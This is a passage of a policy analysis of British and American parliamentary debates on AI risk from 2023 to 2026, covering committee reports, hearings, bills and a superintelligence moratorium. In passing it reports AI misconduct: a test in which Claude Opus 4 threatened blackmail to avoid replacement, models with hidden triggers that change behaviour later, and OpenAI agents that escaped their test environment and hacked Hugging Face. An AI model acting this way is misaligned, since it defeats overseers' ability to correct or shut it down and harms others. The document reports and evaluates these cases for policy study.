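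Two crossbenchers made more limited claims, which were easier to defend and don't fit a division of speakers into believers and sceptics of extinction. Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a lawyer who had reviewed the intelligence agencies' powers, explained how a drug-discovery model that normally discards toxic molecules can be set to look for them instead, and so propose new nerve agents. He cited a published experiment but added that some of the candidates would be false positives and that somebody would still have to synthesise the chemical. Lord Rees of Ludlow, an astronomer, said the headlines about extinction might be scaremongering, but that misuse or malfunction of AI could threaten society on the scale of a pandemic. He worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about dependence on networks whose failure could bring down electricity, GPS or the internet.

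Replying for the government, Viscount Camrose included superintelligence among risks that "may be difficult to quantify and measure". He promised that officials would monitor existential risks, but he did not promise a bill. He pointed to £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce and to the coming summit.

### The Commons committee and the Bletchley summit

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into AI in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), listed twelve challenges for anyone governing AI, from familiar problems such as bias, privacy and copyright to the existential challenge. Listing the existential challenge committed the MPs to little. *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat,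 quotes their view that nobody should see AI as "a form of magic" or expect it to produce sentient machines that can improve themselves. A system can be dangerous without being sentient, so pairing sentience with self-improvement made the serious question of self-improvement sound silly.

The MPs nevertheless urged the government to legislate before other countries did, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press notice, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, called the summit a "golden opportunity" for Britain to lead.

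The countries attending the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 signed a declaration that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as the House of Lords Library records. The declaration therefore recognised loss of control as a possible risk, though it did not require any government to pass a law. At the summit, the British government launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce Camrose had mentioned. The taskforce's original jobs had included building up British AI capabilities and encouraging public bodies to use AI, but the government moved those jobs elsewhere, leaving the institute to test models and do safety research.

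A week after the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister there (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The committee's final report, in May 2024, was the last by any committee in that parliament. In the accompanying notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee judged that leaving AI to the regulators of each sector was right, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if this fell short. This was much calmer than its call for urgent legislation nine months earlier.

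### What the Lords committee said about risk

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its AI inquiry on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. In a debate on 24 July, while the committee was still inviting witnesses, its Conservative chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, warned peers against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present opportunities and risks. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), contains much the same warning. The similarity is a reason to look closely at how the committee got from its evidence to its conclusions. It doesn't prove that the 13 members prejudged the question, and Stowell had also worried aloud about companies releasing technology they could not control.

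The committee looked three years ahead and sorted threats to security and life into three groups. For the first two groups, it used the scale of deaths and costs in the government's National Risk Register.

| Kind of risk | What it covers | How likely | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risk | Cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child abuse images and disinformation; effects from "minor" to "moderate", so at most 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds | The most immediate security risk over the next three years | Faster work on defences |
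| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but impossible to rule out | Warning indicators, and compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models |
| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Concerns "exaggerated" | No distraction from more immediate priorities |

Putting numbers on the word "catastrophic" was useful, because most speakers in both countries left it vague. But the middle group is too wide. It would include both an attack that killed 1,100 people and an engineered pandemic that killed five million. The probabilities of these events may differ enormously, so readers learn little about either from a single judgement of "not likely".

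The committee heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, with Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, as its specialist adviser. One of its central claims was that language models would at first make existing crimes easier rather than create new kinds of danger. It based this on evidence from Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group, Lyric Jain of Logically, which counters disinformation, regulators, the Alan Turing Institute and a government paper. Anley and Jain worked on the attacks and disinformation of the time, so they were good witnesses on the next year or two, but their experience was less relevant to systems nobody had built yet. The committee also heard the opposing view from Stuart Russell, who had warned US senators about loss of control.

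### Why the committee asked for a "rebalance"

The committee believed the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It noted that in 2023 ministers closed the AI Council in July, renamed the taskforce in September to stress risks from the most advanced AI, and two days later disbanded the advisory board of a separate body concerned with the benefits and ethics of data. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute, a research body, thought large technology companies had shaped the summit's agenda.

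The committee also had a practical argument. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that people often learn the skills AI safety needs by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would lose influence over international standards if it did not build and use AI. On this view, a country that concentrates on safety at the expense of its industry eventually loses influence over safety too. This is a reasonable argument about how to divide money and attention, and someone who expects AI to end humanity could accept it.

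Another worry was regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote of a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk". The firm had an interest in light rules, and the committee acknowledged in general terms that witnesses might gain from talking risk up or down. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said big companies might distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Stowell used almost the same phrase in a statement when the report came out. *Large language models and generative AI*, a law firm summary by Whittaker, includes the statement. These motives don't show how large the risk is, because a company can profit from a true warning.

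Others told the committee that the government had the right balance or the right order of priorities. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said only the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, wanted to deal with national security first and opportunities afterwards. The committee's own figures support McLean, as they show little sign that spending had followed the change in tone. The institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, whereas in 2023 alone the government announced £1.4 billion for computing power, mainly to help researchers and businesses.

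Although the committee doubted that AI would cause extinction, it thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. Nobody had agreed on what the warning signs of a catastrophe would be, so the committee wanted the power to test dangerous models to be in place before one happened. This went further than the US Senate's working group was willing to go three months later.

### How the forecasts held up

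The three years covered by the committee's forecast end in February 2027. By December 2026 AI had caused no disaster on the committee's catastrophic scale in Britain, so the forecast looks likely to come true. It was not a demanding forecast, because even a 10 per cent annual chance of such a disaster would have left a 73 per cent chance of three years without one. The committee's refusal to rule out a catastrophe has held up better than its reassurance, since by 2025 several companies could not rule out biological misuse of their own models either.

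The committee's worst case for disinformation was a national election whose result people disputed for years afterwards. Britain held a general election in July 2024 and no such dispute followed. The committee was not wrong, because it had offered this as a reasonable worst case rather than a prediction.

The idea that AI would mostly strengthen existing criminals has proved less accurate. In the summer 2026 incident that Rough describes, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face with no criminal directing them. The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, but the kind of danger was new. The committee had listed loss of control among the ways AI might cause harm, but its section on cyber attacks dealt with people using AI as a tool. It had also noted that models "struggle with multi-step tasks", though it thought they were highly likely to improve within three years, and the incident shows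 how much they did.

The fact that everyone is still alive doesn't show whether fears of extinction are exaggerated, since it would be true before any extinction. But according to Rough, by October 2026 arguments about uncontrollable superintelligence had led governments and major developers to discuss slowing AI down. A committee writing then could still have called the risk small, but it would have found it harder to treat the risk as a distraction from real policy work.

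### Labour's promise

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", with the aim of safe development and use. The sentence did not mention extinction or any other particular danger, or specify which models would count as powerful, who would regulate them or when.

Labour's earlier statements had not been about extinction either. In the July 2023 debate, Lord Bassam of Brighton, speaking for the party, said the government had been slow to recognise AI's dangers and called for the precautionary principle, under which regulators act before there is proof of harm. His examples were fraud, lost jobs and chatbots that radicalise young people. Labour's promise of binding rules for a few companies, like the Lords committee's compulsory tests, could attract both people who feared an AI takeover and people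 who thought the idea absurd. That made the promise easy to support, but it gave ministers little guidance on what the rules should prevent.

The new government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. The Lords finally debated Stowell's report that November. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records that Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was "deeply worried" by the "breakneck pace" of development with hardly any regulation. In October 2026 there was still no law of the kind Labour had promised, although peers and MPs had been demanding one in repeated debates since December 2025.

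## Congress in 2025: superintelligence and the race with China

In 2023 senators mostly brought up China to explain why they would not support a pause, but two years later China was the reason for holding the debate. On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Fourteen members spoke in 100 minutes, mostly about chips, energy, theft and jobs. But four raised the possibility of AI escaping human control, a subject Senator Blumenthal had pursued almost alone in July 2023.

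### The hearing of 25 June 2025

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the contest with China a new Cold War. According to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI, a question that leaves out the possibility that neither would.

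Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, began by describing a stroke patient whom American AI had helped to speak again and a therapy chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents. Turning to China, he showed a robot dog firing a machine gun and announced a bill to keep federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Then he played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he described as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this army a form of AGI and said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". The clip doesn't support that conclusion, because an army outside human control wouldn't obey the government that built it and would defeat that government too.

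However, Krishnamoorthi's remedy covered both countries. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should reach the public "until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He called this "just common sense", but nobody knows how to meet these requirements, as the AI blogger thezvi pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Taken literally, the act would ban AGI until researchers solved that problem. Krishnamoorthi didn't say whose values he meant or what would count as proof, and the bill seems not to have been introduced.

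None of the three witnesses argued that the danger was imaginary. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, came closest to arguing simply for speed. He said the United States could fail "if we take counsel of our fears and slow our momentum", or if it let China steal its innovations.

Mark Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon and now spoke for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the country was in two races. He wanted America to dominate the first, for commercial and military advantage, partly through "deregulation and acceleration". He described the second, to superintelligence, as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. The distinction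 is useful but hard to act on, because the same companies are in both races and use the same chips. Deregulation that helps them win customers may also bring superintelligence closer.

Beall also softened his language at the hearing. Beall (2025) told the committee in writing that the country faced an "existential challenge", but when he read the passage aloud, he called the challenge "strategic".

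Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said America could win the race to "powerful AI", which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027. He said winning was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He described an extreme test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen them do so in the real world.

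Clark then concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The experiment doesn't support the first half of that sentence, because it showed that Anthropic could find the behaviour but didn't show that it could remove it. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, federal testing of models and more use of AI by government agencies. His arguments should be checked, though not dismissed, because export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and government use would bring it customers.

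### Which members came to fear the technology

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. If so, beating China would not make America safe. She had used most of her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, so she had to ask the witnesses to reply in writing.

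Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, changed his argument the most. He began by saying that American innovators would probably win if Congress would "just get out of the way". A few minutes later he said that AI systems effectively write their own rules, and would soon do their own research and development "in ways sometimes that we can't control". Clark replied that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its successor. Moran then asked Beall for the red line that the Chinese must not cross. Beall instead said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed, but still ended by saying that America had to win.

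A year later Moran introduced a bill that would make developers report safety incidents (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). In July 2026 he and Ted Lieu proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, so the hearing alone can't explain his change of mind.

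Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was worried by the blackmail experiment and asked Clark whether he should be. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. As thezvi objected, publishing a danger doesn't remove it. Dunn then asked whether a model could behave well for six months and then change, specifying that he meant "the Chinese AI". Clark said yes, citing Anthropic's own research on hidden triggers. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied, before asking Mahnken what to watch for in China.

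Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". The newsletter Transformer quoted this in *Washington is waking up to AGI* as evidence that legislators were beginning to grasp the risks, but left out what he said next, "Okay. I get it. We have got to win." Johnson had understood Beall to say that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, whereas Beall had warned of a crisis if "any Nation" developed superintelligence today, particularly a hostile one. Johnson's next question was about the location of data centres.

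Other members focused on the contest with China or raised different subjects. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, used the same comparison, and his Iowa colleague Ashley Hinson talked about Chinese theft. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI, but he did so because he distrusted China rather than American companies. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, did question the companies, asking Clark whether independent checks on some high-risk AI should be compulsory.

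Clark thought it was too early to say, because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Anthropic had gone further two years earlier, when its chief executive asked the Senate for compulsory testing. Clark now predicted transformative systems in about 18 months, which left very little time to design tests and then legislate.

### The race argument

No member set out the race argument in full. Reconstructed from the speeches, it goes like this:

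1. The first country to build superintelligence, or something close to it, gains a decisive lead over all others.
2. The country that builds it will control it, so if China is first, the CCP will hold that power.
3. If the United States slows down to make AI safer, China will overtake it.
4. Nobody could check whether China was keeping an agreement to slow down.
5. The United States must therefore not slow down.

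The conclusion depends on China keeping control of its systems and on an agreement being impossible to verify, but nobody at the hearing made either claim.

There is a good case for racing. Krishnamoorthi described a Chinese company's work on AI that could alert police to Uyghurs so officers could arrest them. A government with such uses for weak systems would be dangerous with strong ones. If America stopped alone, China could still develop the technology, perhaps in a worse form. Clark said that DeepSeek's models had the same potential for misuse as American ones but lacked the safeguards. Someone who fears AI catastrophe could therefore want the most careful developer to finish first.

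Whether a lead would be decisive is uncertain. Torres said the first country to reach superintelligence would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century", and compared the contest with the race for the atomic bomb. But the American monopoly on that weapon lasted only four years. Mahnken called China a "fast follower", and Beall pointed out that when American companies publish their models, Chinese developers can download them. If China is good at copying, a faster American pace also gives it more to copy. Recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead decisive, because the leader's AI might improve faster than anyone could imitate it. But Beall said the danger starts with recursive self-improvement, so a speaker who relies on it to show that the lead matters can't also assume that the leader will stay in control of its AI.

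Tokuda and Clark both challenged the assumption that China would control the AI it built, though Clark did so to argue that America should win the race. If China can't manage misbehaving models, it could win with an AI that not even the CCP controls. That gives America a reason to reach powerful AI first, but only if it does so carefully and can then stop others from building an unsafe system, and nobody explained how it would do that.

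The most direct disagreement of the hearing was over speed. Johnson said that safety and speed were "conflicting values" and asked how much a focus on safety would hurt America's chances. Clark compared AI to cars, which people buy because they have airbags and seat belts, and said he saw no trade-off so far. Johnson wanted to believe him but asked Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

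Clark's comparison works for features that customers want, such as reliability, but not for months of tests on a finished model, which delay its release whatever customers think. Later, answering Khanna, Clark himself spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". Beall gave a better reply, arguing that the gap between the two countries matters rather than the speed of either, so America could take more care and keep its lead if it also slowed China through chip controls. Clark told Torres that China was "multiple years" from matching the most advanced chip manufacturing, but a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models.

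Mahnken suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks. But Chinese scientists were discussing them publicly, and the following spring two of them remotely joined a panel at the Capitol. That makes China's indifference a poor assumption for policy, though it doesn't show that Beijing would slow down.

The hearing did not settle whether anyone could check an agreement. When Moulton asked which rules should be non-negotiable, Mahnken said the world was "so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop. Beall was open to discussing limits on superintelligence with China if the two sides could find ways to verify them, but he didn't describe any. There is some hope, though, because Clark and Beall agreed that the competition depends on computing power, and chips and power stations are much easier to count than ideas. Clark expected the industry to need 50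 gigawatts of electricity by 2027. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location, so he evidently believed that some monitoring was possible.

However, Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, and he expected developers to spread training across many sites. Smuggling and dispersed training would both make it easier to cheat on an agreement. Whether anyone could check compliance remains unsettled.

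Despite these doubts, racing could be the right choice, depending on the probabilities and the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese victory from 20 to 40 per cent and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. Racing would then be better only if a catastrophe were less than four times as bad as a Chinese victory, because slowing down would add four times as much risk of a Chinese victory as it removed risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks loss of control is almost impossible would use different numbers and could reasonably want to race. The members who argued for racing at the hearing never made this comparison, because they treated a Chinese victory as the catastrophe.

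### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that would start by measuring the danger of AI. The trade publication FedScoop noted that President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach at the time. The bill resembles the classified testing programme that Beall had asked for in June, though it would cover more than he suggested.

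The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would have to set up a programme to test these systems for dangers including loss of control, deception and use as weapons by America's enemies. Developers would have to take part and give the department the materials it requested, which could include their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could release a system without meeting these requirements, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

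The department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill does not require models to pass the tests, so a company that took part and supplied the information could release its model even if it did badly. The company could also keep using a dangerous model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. The bill is therefore a weaker safeguard than the licences that Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed in 2023. But it would slow American companies much less, so it is harder to oppose on the grounds that America must win the race with China. A supporter of racing could still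 object that a department holding every company's model weights would be an excellent target for Chinese spies.

Some of the bill's definitions are poor. A "loss-of-control scenario" would include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", so a shop's chatbot that offered a forbidden discount would count. Such trivial failures could make the rare serious ones hard to find in the department's data. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that, among other things, could match people at most tasks and might alter itself to escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Matching people is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Including the risks in the definition is a worse flaw, because it assumes the answer to a question that the programme is supposed to investigate.

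The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. By June 2026 it had gone no further, according to the page *S. 2938* on the bill tracker LegisLetter.

### Sanders's panel and the 10 to 20 per cent estimate

Nobody at the June hearing put a number on the chance of human extinction. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, did so during a panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that he had convened the panel himself. Citizen Portal's AI-written article *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026) wrongly described it as a hearing of the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, perhaps because Sanders was the senior member of the committee's minority. The committee did hold a hearing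 on AI on 9 October 2025, about patients, workers, children and families, but none of Sanders's panellists was among the five witnesses listed in ACTE's *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Potential Uses of AI* (2025).

Sanders chose all four speakers and asked the questions himself, whereas at a hearing members of both parties could have questioned the experts and the majority could have invited a sceptic. He asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating in giving "a 10 to 20% chance" that AI wipes out humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said such warnings were "sugarcoating it", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

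Tegmark said that if people went ahead with completely unregulated AI, the chance that they would "basically end civilization as we know it" was "a lot higher than 20%". His estimate was for something different from Hinton's, because a civilization can end without everyone dying and some regulation already existed. Tegmark said he based his view on a recent conference paper by his group, but he didn't explain how it led to the number. Instead he told the audience to visit the zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages. The comparison is a vivid reason to worry about superintelligence, but it doesn't help estimate whether the chance of disaster is 2 per cent or 80.

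David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acted. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that the warnings were not exaggerated but gave no number. He argued that nobody has a scientifically proven way to keep superintelligence safe. That is a good reason for caution, but it can't support any particular percentage. Sanders asked the fourth panellist, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, about international cooperation instead of whether the warnings were overstated, although Broadband Breakfast wrote that all four agreed they were not.

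Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, called the idea of a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative". He said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", which in effect answered the question Tokuda had asked ten months earlier. He wanted American and Chinese scientists to develop safety standards together. As an adviser to the Chinese government, Xue has an obvious interest in persuading Americans not to race, but Beall had made much the same point about superintelligence while calling for American dominance in everything else.

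Sanders told the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat." This was wrong, since Blumenthal had held a hearing on it in 2023 and Schumer had devoted a closed forum to AI risks, although neither had led to a law.

Critics objected more to the guest list than to the estimates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard, which assumes that a standard set by the United States would be safe. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet the Chinese president, scientists from the two countries could meet too (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). In September 2026, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

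## The House of Lords and Westminster Hall debates of December 2025 to February 2026

In January 2026, the House of Lords debated whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. No member at the congressional hearing of June 2025 had asked for a halt to work on it. The Lords debate was one of five occasions in eight weeks when members of the British Parliament pressed ministers about AI that people might fail to control. The ministers agreed that the danger deserved study but never said whether they would support a moratorium.

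### How the debates came about

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the first debate on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs debate without voting. According to Hansard (2025), he thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, and defined his subject as the possibility that AI could "directly harm or kill people". Most of the 14 members who followed spent their time on other subjects, such as scams, novelists' copyright and how LinkedIn treats women's posts. But Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru discussed superintelligence, and asked for a global prohibition until people understand it and can control it.

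Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, had experimented with an AI copy of himself, which he commissioned to answer constituents' queries. Users could get it to say things that weren't true when its limits were loose, but with strict limits it was hardly better than an ordinary chatbot, and he shut it down.

The second debate grew out of a warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service. In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, he spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control, and The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem. According to the House of Lords Library, McCallum also said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself on the whole a tech optimist. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, the Conservative who had spoken about extinction in July 2023, quoted the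 warning in the question he submitted for debate on 8 January. In his speech, he left out the words "potential future" and then recommended *Ex Machina*, a film in which an AI stops people from switching it off (Hansard, 2026).

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, raised superintelligence twice in one week. On 26 January he asked an oral question about regulating it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and three days later he opened the short debate on a moratorium. On 3 February Baroness Berger, also Labour, asked ministers when they expected superintelligence to arrive.

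### ControlAI's part in the speeches

ControlAI is a small non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Four of the 22 speeches by peers other than ministers on 8 and 29 January acknowledged its help. Fairfax thanked it on 8 January, and Hunt and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, did so on 29 January (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution to the control problem was in sight.

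ControlAI makes a larger claim in its *2025 Impact report*, which says that its work "sparked" both Lords debates. That work could plausibly explain the timing of the debates, but Fairfax was interested in the subject before ControlAI's campaign. He told the Lords that he first spoke on it in his twenties, and his July 2023 speech came more than a year before ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians.

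Its influence on the wording is easier to trace. ControlAI's campaign statement begins with Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads, who "have stated" that extinction risk should be a global priority. Fairfax introduced the 2023 extinction statement with the same three groups in the same order. Foster described superintelligence as capable of "compromising our national security and upending international stability". *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) quotes a nearly identical description from an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which a supporter of the campaign proposed two months after Foster spoke. Foster also warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes", three weeks after Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, had warned of "scrambling for retroactive solutions". She may have remembered his speech, since she had spoken in the same debate. Either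 way, a fact or phrase that recurs in several of these speeches shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence.

ControlAI's campaign statement asks for less than some peers implied. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reproduces the full text, which says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but doesn't mention a ban. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed a ban first among its proposals. Viscount Camrose and Baroness Kidron, whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names as supporters, both spoke on 8 January and did not ask for a ban.

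By ControlAI's count, about half of the British legislators it briefs go on to support it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that the group's policy advisers had met more than 70 legislators by mid-May 2025, over a third of them MPs. The AI industry focused on ministers instead. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one, according to lgonza. This analysis comes from people who work with ControlAI, and it compares meetings with ministers to a campaign aimed at backbenchers. But it may help explain why the ministers' replies had so little to do with the peers' speeches.

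### What each speaker argued

On 8 January most speakers described a grave danger and then asked for something fairly vague.

| Speaker | Threat named | Source cited | Inference drawn | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | Extinction through superintelligence, possibly by 2030 | MI5; 2023 extinction statement; Anthropic's chief executive; *Ex Machina* | The builders admit the danger and race anyway, so governments must stop them | Recognise the threat; no superintelligence on British soil; an international ban |
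| Colgrain | Deepfakes, fraud, threats to national security | Unnamed news stories | Unclear policy is bad for business and for safety | A clear plan that doesn't slow growth |
| Kidron | Dependence on foreign systems that nobody answers for | A defence contract; US security strategy; an unnamed expert | A state that can't inspect or leave a system doesn't control it | Audit in Britain; domestic suppliers; a stronger AI Security Institute |
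| Foster | Unintended harm from superintelligence; chatbots that harm children | MI5; Geoffrey Hinton; a Commonwealth conference | Developers don't understand their systems, so good intentions aren't enough | The regulation Labour promised; common international rules |
| Goldsmith | Extinction; loss of control | 2023 extinction statement; March 2023 pause letter; Anthropic | The people giving the warning built the technology, so nobody can call them Luddites | A ban until control is possible; checks on chips and data centres |
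| Bennett | Breakdown of services that rely on AI | A power cut in Berlin; a think tank; unnamed experts | AI needs power, cables and sound data, and all can fail | None stated |
| Browning | Harm to society, finances and mental health | Institution of Engineering and Technology | Parliament acted too late on the internet and may do so again | A timetable |
| Cass | Superintelligence, perhaps within five years | Jack Clark of Anthropic | If executives are worried, everyone should be | Legislation |
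| Ritchie | Loss of control through self-improving AI; extinction | Anthropic; OpenAI; 2023 extinction statement; ControlAI | The companies admit the risk and have no solution | Legislation and accountability |
| Harding | AGI that gets out of control | MI5; the Warnock report | Britain settled the ethics of embryo research early and could do the same here | A similar inquiry |
| Clement-Jones | Loss of control; autonomous hacking | Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; Mustafa Suleyman | Voluntary measures are failing | Binding law; training; attention to energy use |
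| Camrose | Loss of control | MI5; Lords Library; Vladimir Putin | For some countries, speed pays better than safety, so national rules won't be enough | A shared definition of AGI; global standards |
| Leong (minister) | AI too fast or autonomous to control | MI5; AI Security Institute | Without shared science, governments may do too little or too much | Research; existing regulators |

Hunt proposed a specific remedy in the title of his 29 January debate, which improved the speeches because peers could disagree with it. Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium or ban, four opposed one or thought it would fail, and Baroness Neville-Jones wanted one but thought it impossible for now.

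| Speaker | Threat named | Source cited | Inference drawn | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Loss of control; biological and autonomous weapons | Dario Amodei; Demis Hassabis; AI Security Institute | No country gains from losing control, so agreement is possible | An international moratorium |
| Neville-Jones | Catastrophe through loss of control | An unnamed case of an AI escaping onto the internet | Washington would obstruct a moratorium, so Britain must act by itself | Consultation; compulsory company reports and audits |
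| Strasburger | Extinction, tyranny, war, engineered diseases | Company heads; Hinton; a survey; reviews of expert estimates | Even a small chance is intolerable | A moratorium and binding international rules |
| Tarassenko | "Real risks" from AGI | A Google DeepMind paper; Hinton; Yann LeCun; Amodei; Hassabis; colleagues | Experts disagree about superintelligence and nobody could enforce a moratorium | An ethics commission; consultation on compulsory testing |
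| Bishop of Hereford | AI with its own goals but no wisdom or love | Thomas Aquinas; Amodei; blackmail experiments | Intelligence alone can lead to very bad actions | A moratorium until AI has those virtues and a safe off switch |
| Stevenson | Regulators unable to cope | A research centre at Glasgow | Curiosity is part of being human, so research must go on | No suppression; better regulatory structures |
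| Foster | Extinction; AI-run cyber attacks | Anthropic; Hassabis; Hinton; a 2025 call for a ban | The danger crosses borders and support for a ban is growing | An international ban |
| Patel | AI that thinks for itself and designs weapons | Company heads; Yuval Harari; Descartes | Moratoriums fail, but people are clever enough to find controls | Measured regulation with other countries |
| Clement-Jones | Loss of control | Bengio; Russell; Amodei; a call for "red lines" | Nobody can regulate the use of something cleverer than the regulator | Red lines on development; binding law |
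| Markham | Misaligned AI; a rogue state or al-Qaeda that builds it first | Unnamed "knowledgeable people"; blackmail experiments | Rivals would cheat unseen, so a moratorium would bind only the West | More testing; kill switches that everyone can have |
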